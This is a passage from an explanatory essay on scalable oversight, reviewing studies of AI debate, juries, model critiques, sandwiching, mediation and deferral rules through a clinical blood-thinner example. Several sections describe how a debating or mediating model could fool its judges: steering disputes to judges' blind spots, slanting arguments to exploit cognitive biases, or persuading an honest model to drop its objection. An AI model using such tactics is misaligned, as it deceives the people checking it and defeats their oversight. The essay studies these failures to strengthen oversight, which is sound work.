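| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), and the small fall after consultancy was not. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its 16-point gain looks better than it is. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, the group's expected score would still have risen to 50%. The final result, 53 right out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing, because coin tosses would land at least that far from half about one time in six.

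The judges' changes of answer are better evidence that debate helped. Judges who changed answers at random would abandon right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. After debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%, which random changes might produce. Consultancy nevertheless raised judges' confidence by 16 points, more than debate did.

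It is less certain that debate beats consultancy. Carro and colleagues report no significance test of that comparison for human judges. A rough calculation from their figures gives *p* of about 0.25 for the difference in final accuracy and about 0.03 for the difference in improvement. The second value is not corrected for multiple tests, and the two groups started ten points apart. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people judge better after reading a debate, but it is only weak evidence that debate helps them more than a single adviser would.

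Debate helped people with a false general belief most, raising their accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one. However, those with a false belief had more room to improve and were still wrong more often than right after the debate, and neither change was significant on its own. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, because no outside experts checked the statements. For example, one general statement marked as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which someone could reasonably reject if they took it to mean whole working organs.

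In another condition, people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67% for accuracy after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, partly because this result is close to the 57.6% in the main condition. But the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so a large loss of benefit is possible.

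Confidence after a debate gave some indication of accuracy. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left only 27.6% of the judgements.

Model judges gave mixed results on the same material. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included most of these facts, so debate could add little. Some small models' answers depended on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

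### Checking an answer one already believes

Carro and colleagues told their judges not to look anything up, though a pharmacist checking a draft would. But looking things up may not prevent confirmation bias. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received guidance from the same model on what to research to test its claims.

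The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching online, even when those answers were wrong. This setting resembles a clinic more than ordinary consultancy does, because the model gave its own answer rather than an assigned one, and people knew it was usually right. A reviewer in that position has good reason to expect the draft to be correct, and may search until she finds something that agrees with it. The main experiment did not include debate, so it did not test whether an opponent would have helped.

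A smaller experiment, in which 192 people answered questions while chatting freely with GPT-3.5, came somewhat closer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right only 69% of the time. Those who also read one short argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the model gave.

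Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' well-known 2022 finding that people talking to a model outperformed both the people and the model alone. On the factual questions in that study, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they had no conversation. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions may also take longer to discuss.

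That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model is right on 75% of questions whether or not she knows them. If she answers the ones she knows and accepts the model's answer to the rest, together they get

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5%

right. The model alone would get 75%, and she would get 65% if she guessed the questions she didn't know. Yet she hasn't caught a single error outside her own knowledge. Once a model knows everything she knows, her review adds nothing, and all its remaining mistakes are ones she would approve.

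### Slanted arguments

A judge with no prior opinion can still respond to how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, one side's arguments were slanted to appeal to one of four known weaknesses in human judgement: a preference for longer answers, a preference for technical-sounding language, the pull of early information, and a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning.

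The slanted side gained 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone. There is good evidence that the slants worked overall, but not enough to tell which ones did.

The 8.6-point effect was measured on debates selected for their power to sway a model. Before people read the slanted debates, Liu and colleagues showed each one to six model judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the slanted side and none moved away, and otherwise had it rewritten. An ordinary debater that happened to be wordy might have much less effect. But training a debater to win against a model judge would also select for that power, and far more thoroughly than a few rewrites.

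Slanting helped both the side that was right and the side that was wrong. If both debaters learn to slant equally well, the effects might roughly cancel. The honest side is at a disadvantage only if slanting helps a false answer more than a true one, or if being honest means not slanting. The study assigned the slants, so it can't show which of these would happen in training.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. That gap is much larger than the effect of the slant, but the experiment had only four stories. The same side spoke first every time a story was used, so the gap may partly reflect culprits who were easier to identify in the two stories where their accuser spoke first. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was only about 52%. Showing half the judges each order, as Carro and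 colleagues did, at least stops speaking order from favouring one answer overall.

Noticing the slant may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly named the slanted side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they named it after giving their verdict, and people are probably more likely to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. A clinic could ask reviewers to name the study or test result that decided their verdict. Nobody has yet shown that asking this improves verdicts, and attention to physical clues may help more in detective stories than in medicine.

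### Judge hacking and the argument for juries

Predictable mistakes by a judge are more dangerous than random ones because they allow judge hacking, as when Alice steered the prime-counting debate towards 91. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable whenever judges make systematic errors, since debaters can move the argument to a blind spot. He proposes having a jury of people decide as a partial remedy.

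For example, suppose a panel has three judges. The first wrongly believes that 91 is prime, the second that 87 (3 × 29) is prime, and the third that 119 (7 × 17) is prime. Alice can still steer the dispute to 91, but the other two judges will outvote the first. She loses whichever number she picks, because no number fools two judges. If two judges share the mistake about 91, however, the panel is as easy to beat as a single judge.

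A jury can still be fooled even if its judges' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about one number in a thousand, chosen at random. About three numbers in a million will then fool at least two of them. Alice has to search roughly 300 times as many numbers to fool the jury as to fool a single judge, which might stop her if searching is slow. But a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers still contains many that would work.

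We can learn little from the experiments with people about how judges would perform against a debater that has learned where people fail. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters defended fixed, assigned statements and couldn't search for the claim judges were most likely to get wrong. Their results therefore describe average performance.

### Votes and shared errors

On ordinary questions, the value of a panel is a matter of arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, a majority is right with probability

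*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With *p* = 0.65 this gives 0.275 + 0.444, or about 72%. With *p* = 0.45 it gives about 43%. Voting therefore improves accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time.

| Each judge is right on | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
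|---|---|---|
| 65% of questions, independently | 72% | 80% |
| 45% of questions, independently | 43% | 39% |
| 95% of most questions, but 20% of those where all share a misconception (65% overall) | 64% | 61% |

The judges in the last row are individually as accurate as those in the first, but their errors cluster. Each judge is right 95% of the time on 60 of every hundred questions, but only 20% of the time on the other 40 because of a shared misconception. A majority of three is right 99% of the time on the first set, where there was little room to improve, and 10% of the time on the second. Overall, the panel is slightly less accurate than one judge, and a panel of seven is worse still. This is what Voudouris means by warning that juries can amplify error when jurors share a bias.

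In the simplest case, three judges who always give the same verdict are right 65% of the time, the same as one judge. Three pharmacists who learned the same mistaken rule about miconazole gel would be an example. To get the gain in the first row, a clinic needs judges who make mistakes on different questions. It can only find out whether it has them by giving them the same cases with known answers and counting how often they get the same case wrong.

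Carro and colleagues report that human judges did best when their votes were combined. Groups of three went from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it by simple majority, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028). However, the researchers assembled the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate separately, rather than convening real panels. This did ensure that judges could not influence one another.

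Majority voting accounts for part of the 19-point gain. The individuals in these groups improved by a net 13 points, and majority voting amplifies an improvement that takes individual accuracy from below 50% to above it. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individual judges were right between 54% and 63% of the time after debate. For judges in that range, the formula predicts that a majority of three would be right between 56% and 69% of the time, so the groups' 62.5% is about what one would expect. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups only slightly, from 45 to 47 out of 72.

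Discussion raised people's confidence without clearly improving their accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person deliberated with two model judges that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence also rose by five points. A clinic that treats agreement after a meeting as a sign of correctness would be misled, and would do better to record each doctor's verdict before the meeting starts.

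Results from panels of models suggest how discussion can make judgements less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with an assigned belief, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they were free to disagree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges with the true background belief changed their answers somewhat more often than those with the false one, though that difference may be due to chance. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

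Mixed panels did better in discussion. When the seven judges were drawn from different models and given different demographic profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the profiles together, so they can't say which helped. The result is plausible because copies of one model are likely to share its misconceptions, and seven identical opinions from them are not much more informative than one.

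### Who should sit on the panel

All this assumes that one verdict is correct. Carro and colleagues avoided questions without a settled answer, because a change of opinion on those wouldn't show that judgement had improved. The man with the blood thinner needs a panel of experts for some parts of his question, such as how much the drug lowers his risk of a stroke. But a panel's vote can't settle whether he should fear a stroke more than a bleed, because that question has no single correct answer.

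Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of patients and 30% of doctors would choose to stay on the drug in his position. The formula for three independent votes now gives the chance that a panel favours staying on the drug, which is 65% for three patients picked at random and 22% for three doctors. Neither panel is more accurate. Whoever invited doctors instead of patients has therefore largely decided the outcome, perhaps without realising they were making a choice.

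*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes that developers explicitly choose whose judgements count when people disagree about how a model should label something. The developer specifies which groups belong on a jury and in what proportions. The system then predicts how individual jurors would label the item and combines their predicted votes. Under the usual majority label, a group with few annotators rarely affects the result.

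An explicit jury lets others see who was chosen and dispute the choice, which they can't do when the composition is an accident of recruitment. It doesn't settle who should be on the jury. Treating members of a group as interchangeable is also risky, since two 78-year-old men with the same diagnosis may fear different things.

The man with the blood thinner is the only juror who matters for his own treatment. A panel is more useful when the clinic has to adopt one rule for many people. For example, it might have to decide how strongly the system should urge patients to phone before stopping a drug, when a stern message will frighten some patients and a mild one will leave others to stop without calling. Patients who have had a stroke, patients who have had a serious bleed, and the carers who would live with either outcome all have a claim to a seat on the panel. The clinic could reasonably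 give them more votes than the cardiologists, who can tell them how often each outcome happens but not how bad it would be.

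## Critiques, questioning and mediation as help for a reviewer

Few clinics can convene a panel for every draft. Usually one reviewer checks one proposed answer, and any help has to come from a model. The model can write a critique of the answer, or the reviewer can question the model in a conversation. A third option is mediation, in which two models that disagree discuss their differences until they agree or identify the crux, the disputed point on which their answers depend.

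| Form of help | What the reviewer sees | What she must do |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | The draft and a list of possible faults | Decide which faults are real and notice any that the list omits |
| Conversation | The draft and replies to her own questions | Think of useful questions and judge the replies |
| Mediated exchange | Two answers, the arguments between them, and an agreement or a crux | Check the crux, or decide whether to trust the agreement |

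A critique shows the reviewer where to look. In a conversation, she has to work that out herself, which is hard if she doesn't know what she has missed. Mediation requires the least work from her but makes her depend heavily on the two models' honesty.

### Written critiques

Critiques should help a reviewer because confirming a fault is easier than finding it. A pharmacist may not think to check a mouth gel for interactions, but once she reads about one in a critique, she can look it up in a minute. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 era and summaries of stories and articles. Paid labellers listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. The writers of some summaries had planted a subtle fault.

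Labellers with critiques found the planted fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' objections valid, and 73% of the others'. Because the assisted labellers raised more objections in total, they also seem to have raised more false alarms. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

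A critique that mentions no serious fault gives a reviewer little reassurance. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect a bad answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. A model may therefore rate a draft as flawed without explaining the flaw in its critique.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of its critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so that the locations of these errors were known. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic model missed in at least one of three attempts. Raters who knew about the inserted bug then scored critiques without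 knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each task. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But contractors had already spotted all of these errors, so the comparison can't measure how well a critic finds errors that people overlook.

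Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug. They were also more likely to include quibbles and bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ produces longer lists, which catch more errors and raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for the people who use the critiques. The best setting depends on how much time the reviewer has, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain a serious error. Short critiques flag 5 of those 10 and 9 sound drafts, while long critiques flag 8 of the 10 and 36 sound drafts. A pharmacist who can check every flag catches three more errors with the long critiques but has to make 30 more checks. If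 she has time for only 14 checks and picks flags at random, she catches all 5 errors with the short critiques but an average of about 2.5 with the long ones.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than those of the model alone but made fewer spurious claims, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing such claims. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, perhaps because the form already contained the model's critique when they started.

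CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and part of the gain may come from choosing which answers to reread.

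### When a critic's message helps

Both of these studies used models that are now several generations old. The May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which a critic chose whether to endorse a proposed answer, used newer models, but its judges were also models and no people took part.

In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer. One of these gains shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairings showed no benefit. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show what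 happens when only one fails.

Elasky and colleagues describe a programming task that asks for a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, because the whole tree has size *n* and the subtrees at the other *n* − 1 points each have size at least 1. With *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the program would therefore try to build a tree that can't exist. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic.

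In another task, the critic correctly reported that a program gave the wrong result for *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and dismissed the objection. Having a critic also made this judge check for itself less often, in 16–31% of its correct verdicts compared with 67–82% without a critic.

In the successful pairings, the critic's first message provided almost all the benefit. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues think that once a judge has checked a good objection, further argument rarely changes the verdict. The judges' scores also ended up within three points of the critic's, which leaves little for a rebuttal to add and suggests that the critic's ability limits the benefit. The critics erred mostly by endorsing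 wrong answers, so a reviewer should be more wary of a critic's approval than of its objections.

### Questioning the model

To test whether a conversation helps a reviewer, researchers need a task that she can't do unaided but that someone else can, so that her work can be marked. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses tasks on which a model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who assess the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the full procedure, in which the non-experts get no help from experts or their writings and stop when they are confident that they have succeeded. If the experts find that the supervision method failed, the researchers revise it and start again.

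The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be available to check the results once models know more than all humans. Cotra's example was whether a group without clinical training could get only appropriate medical advice from a language model.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. An existing answer key replaced the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant. They answered exam questions from many subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit.

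| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points or more above both unaided people and the model alone, but the results for each group come from only four participants and 100 questions per condition. The researchers had removed a fifth person from each group because they scored higher than the model without help, at 84% and 89%. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but these exclusions also removed the participants the model was least likely to help. The assisted participants could also be badly overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of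 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

The participants' notes describe useful techniques, such as asking the model for individual facts before asking for an answer. Some participants also put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. A pharmacist could ask in one conversation whether miconazole gel enters the bloodstream and in another whether it is safe with warfarin. If both answers are yes, she should check further. Consistent answers would be less informative, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every conversation.

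Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage from assistance in either of their more recent studies, in which participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. They limit the conclusion to cases where the model is already highly accurate, but a clinic would be unlikely to use a less accurate one.

Since a judge can score well on accuracy by simply believing a mostly truthful model, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead measure how much better the model does by arguing for the truth:

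log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that she gives the wrong answer after a model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the model, both probabilities are 1 and her score is zero.

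Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues applied a variant of this measure to 100 school mathematics problems. Letting the judge question a single model did worse than either giving the judge no help or showing it one written argument. They suggest that the exchange gave the model more opportunity to manipulate the judge. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so the result points to a possible risk in such conversations but does not measure how people would respond.

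### Narrowing a disagreement to its crux

Professional mediators help the parties to a dispute reach agreement instead of declaring a winner. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, apply this idea to models:

1. Two models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, the procedure continues.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies a crux, such as a disputed premise or step of reasoning.
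3. Each reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes a new argument. They return to step 2 until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A judge reads the whole exchange and gives the final answer.

In the debate format used for comparison, the models had to defend their first answers throughout. The test used 620 instances in which the two models disagreed on an expert-level question and one of them was right. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were the judges in the main comparison, and no person judged any of the exchanges.

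| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer, no judge | 64.6% |

The 12.9-point improvement over debate is large, but debate is a weak baseline. Tossing a coin to choose between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. Always taking the stronger model's answer would have beaten Disagreement Resolution, though a clinic may not know in advance which model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model started with the right answer about half the time, so always trusting either one would have scored about 50%. Across that version's twelve conditions, Disagreement Resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%, which is better evidence that the exchange itself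 helps.

The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the judge had little influence. If the models end up agreeing on the right answer with probability *t* and still disagree with probability *d*, and the judge accepts every agreement and resolves a share *q* of the disagreements correctly, then

accuracy = *t* + *q* × *d*.

With *d* at 0.04, replacing a judge who guesses at random (*q* = 0.5) with one who is always right (*q* = 1) adds only two percentage points. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, even though the transcript showed that the models had initially disagreed.

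The models often agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The accuracy figures imply that this happened on about a third of the questions. In each of these cases, one model had started with the right answer and then abandoned it. The models' stated confidence gave little warning, because they mostly reported high confidence even when they agreed on a wrong answer.

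The method assumes that both models follow instructions and reason in good faith. Jiang and colleagues say that debate would be similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. That seems too generous to their method. In debate an honest opponent keeps objecting to a false answer until the end, but here a dishonest model can win by persuading the honest one to agree and stop objecting.

Disagreement Resolution helped the weakest judges most. For one pair of models, they did an average of 6.3 points better with it than with debate. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate. If people behave similarly, which nobody tested here, a cardiologist might learn more from reading two models continue to disagree about anticoagulants than from reading how they settled it.

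### Does a person with AI help beat either alone?

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants working with the model outperformed both the model alone and participants working alone. To find out how common this is, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update from the same group, repeats the analysis with newer studies.

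| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI clearly helps people, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, so the rise of language models does not seem to have reversed the pattern. The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include a score for the AI alone, so the rest can show that AI helped people but not whether working with people improved on the AI's own score.

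Whether combining people with AI helps depends largely on which is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, combinations gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people were stronger alone, and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study in which people did several tasks with AI predictions of the same accuracy. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

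A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI either corrects an error or creates one. If people overruled it on 20 reviews in every 100, the fall in accuracy from 73% to 69% would mean that they corrected 8 errors and created 12. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. As models become more accurate than reviewers on more medical questions, more of the reviewers' work may resemble the hotel task.

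Results varied widely between experiments, and the averages mostly concern decisions between fixed options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could be chance. A clinic may also need human review for legal or ethical reasons, even where it reduces accuracy somewhat.

In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same experiments and suggests that explanations may help, and that telling people afterwards whether they were right may help too. Bowman and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every question, but their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves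 of the work. A doctor advising a patient about anticoagulants usually gets no such feedback.

### Help with the blood-thinner draft

Suppose the system has drafted this reply to the 78-year-old: "Falls are not a reason to stop your blood thinner. Keep taking it as usual, and mention the falls at your next check-up." He hit his head in the second fall but hasn't said so, and the pharmacist reviewing the draft doesn't know.

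A critic might object that the draft doesn't tell the man to seek urgent care after a blow to the head. The pharmacist can confirm this by rereading two sentences, and the warning is worth adding whether or not he was hurt. The critic might also claim that the Swiss study proves that people who fall repeatedly have more major bleeding. That claim is wrong, because the study's overall result was inconclusive, but the pharmacist will find this out only if she opens the study.

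In a conversation, she could ask what the draft assumes. The model might reply that it assumed he takes an anticoagulant and has normal kidneys. She would then know what to ask the surgery, but if she keeps asking the model about his kidneys, it may produce a confident guess.

A mediated exchange would be most useful if one model recommended stopping and the other continuing. They might arrive at the same crux as Alice and Bob, which was how many bleeds the patient would accept to avoid one stroke, and the pharmacist can ask him that. However, the procedure encourages the models to agree, so one might adopt the other's answer and leave her with a recommendation that depends on a preference he never expressed. For questions like his, she could instruct the models to end the exchange when they reach a crux that concerns the patient's values, and report it to her.

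None of this will help if every model assumes that the patient takes an anticoagulant when he meant aspirin, so the pharmacist still has to ask him. She could also have the model list interactions and omissions, collect the facts about him herself, and let him decide which risk he would rather take. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance between people and AI. The average gain over the better of people or AI alone was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether such a division works better than having a person review the whole answer.

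## Deciding which answers a person should see

A good deferral rule selects the questions where a person is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the time spent.

### The deferral rule

Let *e*ₘ be the probability that the model's answer to a case is wrong, and *e*ₕ the probability that the answer is wrong after a person has dealt with it. A wrong answer causes a loss *L*, and a review costs *c*. If the clinic sends the model's answer automatically, it expects to lose *e*ₘ × *L*. If it defers, it expects to lose *e*ₕ × *L* + *c*. It should therefore defer when

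(*e*ₘ − *e*ₕ) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the model is wrong 4% of the time, a wrong answer costs 10,000 and a review costs 50.

| Reviewer's error rate | Loss prevented per case | After the cost of review | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 150 | Yes |
| 3.5% | 50 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| 3.8% | 20 | −30 | No |
| 5% | −100 | −150 | No |

High stakes alone don't justify a review. The reviewer in the last row would do ten times as much damage if she handled cases where an error cost 100,000.

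The model's and the person's error rates must both be measured on the kind of question being assigned. Suppose a clinic receives 900 routine questions and 100 about drug interactions. The model gets 2% of the routine ones and 22% of the others wrong, which makes 18 + 22 = 40 errors, or 4% overall. A pharmacist who gets 5% of both kinds wrong has a higher overall error rate than the model. But her error rate on interactions is 17 percentage points lower, so with a loss of 10,000 per error, she prevents an expected loss of 17% × 10,000 = 1,700 per question. The clinic should therefore send her all the interaction questions and none of the routine ones.

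A question that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer. If the 78-year-old hasn't said which drug he takes, the pharmacist doesn't know either, so the system should ask him rather than the pharmacist. The estimate of the human error rate must also account for automation bias. A reviewer who approves whatever the model proposes has the same error rate as the model, so her review costs 50 without preventing any errors.

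### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases it answers, and also reduces the error rate among those answers if its confidence is informative. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), a model judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate, and it was wrong on 12.3% of them. Setting aside the 280 sentences on which it was least confident would reduce coverage to 85% and the error rate on the rest to about 7.6%.

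That calculation uses only the model's error rate, which is one of the two parts of the deferral rule. It doesn't show whether anyone would do better than the model on the 280 sentences.

Learning to defer also takes the person's performance into account. Jain and colleagues trace the approach to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Developers train the system on cases that record both the correct answer and what a person decided, so that it can learn where the person does better. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, the system chooses between the possible answers and "defer". A clinic would need many records of its own pharmacists' decisions on questions with known answers, including questions that the model would normally handle. Jain and colleagues object that these methods treat the person's behaviour as fixed, although people improve with practice and react to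 what the system shows them.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe another way to estimate error rates case by case. They train a separate program that uses features such as a text's length, readability and topic to predict whether a model judge's score will be close to an expert's. They use the predictions to choose juries of models. A clinic could also use them to send a case to a person when no model judge looks reliable, though they did not test this.

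### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Take *n* questions with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
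4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 questions and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when all the scores are sorted together, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although poor probabilities tend to produce larger sets.

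A clinic might answer automatically when the set contains one answer and defer to a person when it contains several. But the 90% doesn't apply to the automatic answers. Out of 1,000 questions, about 100 sets will miss the right answer. If 600 sets contain a single answer and all the misses fall among them, nearly 17% of the automatic answers will be wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all kinds of question. Sets meet the 90% target exactly if they contain the right answer for 97% of 800 routine questions and 62% of 200 difficult ones. The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change, for example because doctors begin to prescribe a new anticoagulant. If a system builds its sets from sampled candidate answers and none of them is right, no threshold can produce a set that contains the right answer. The method also needs each question to have one right answer, so it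 can't be applied to the man's choice between risking a stroke and risking a bleed.

### Signals from the answer-selection process

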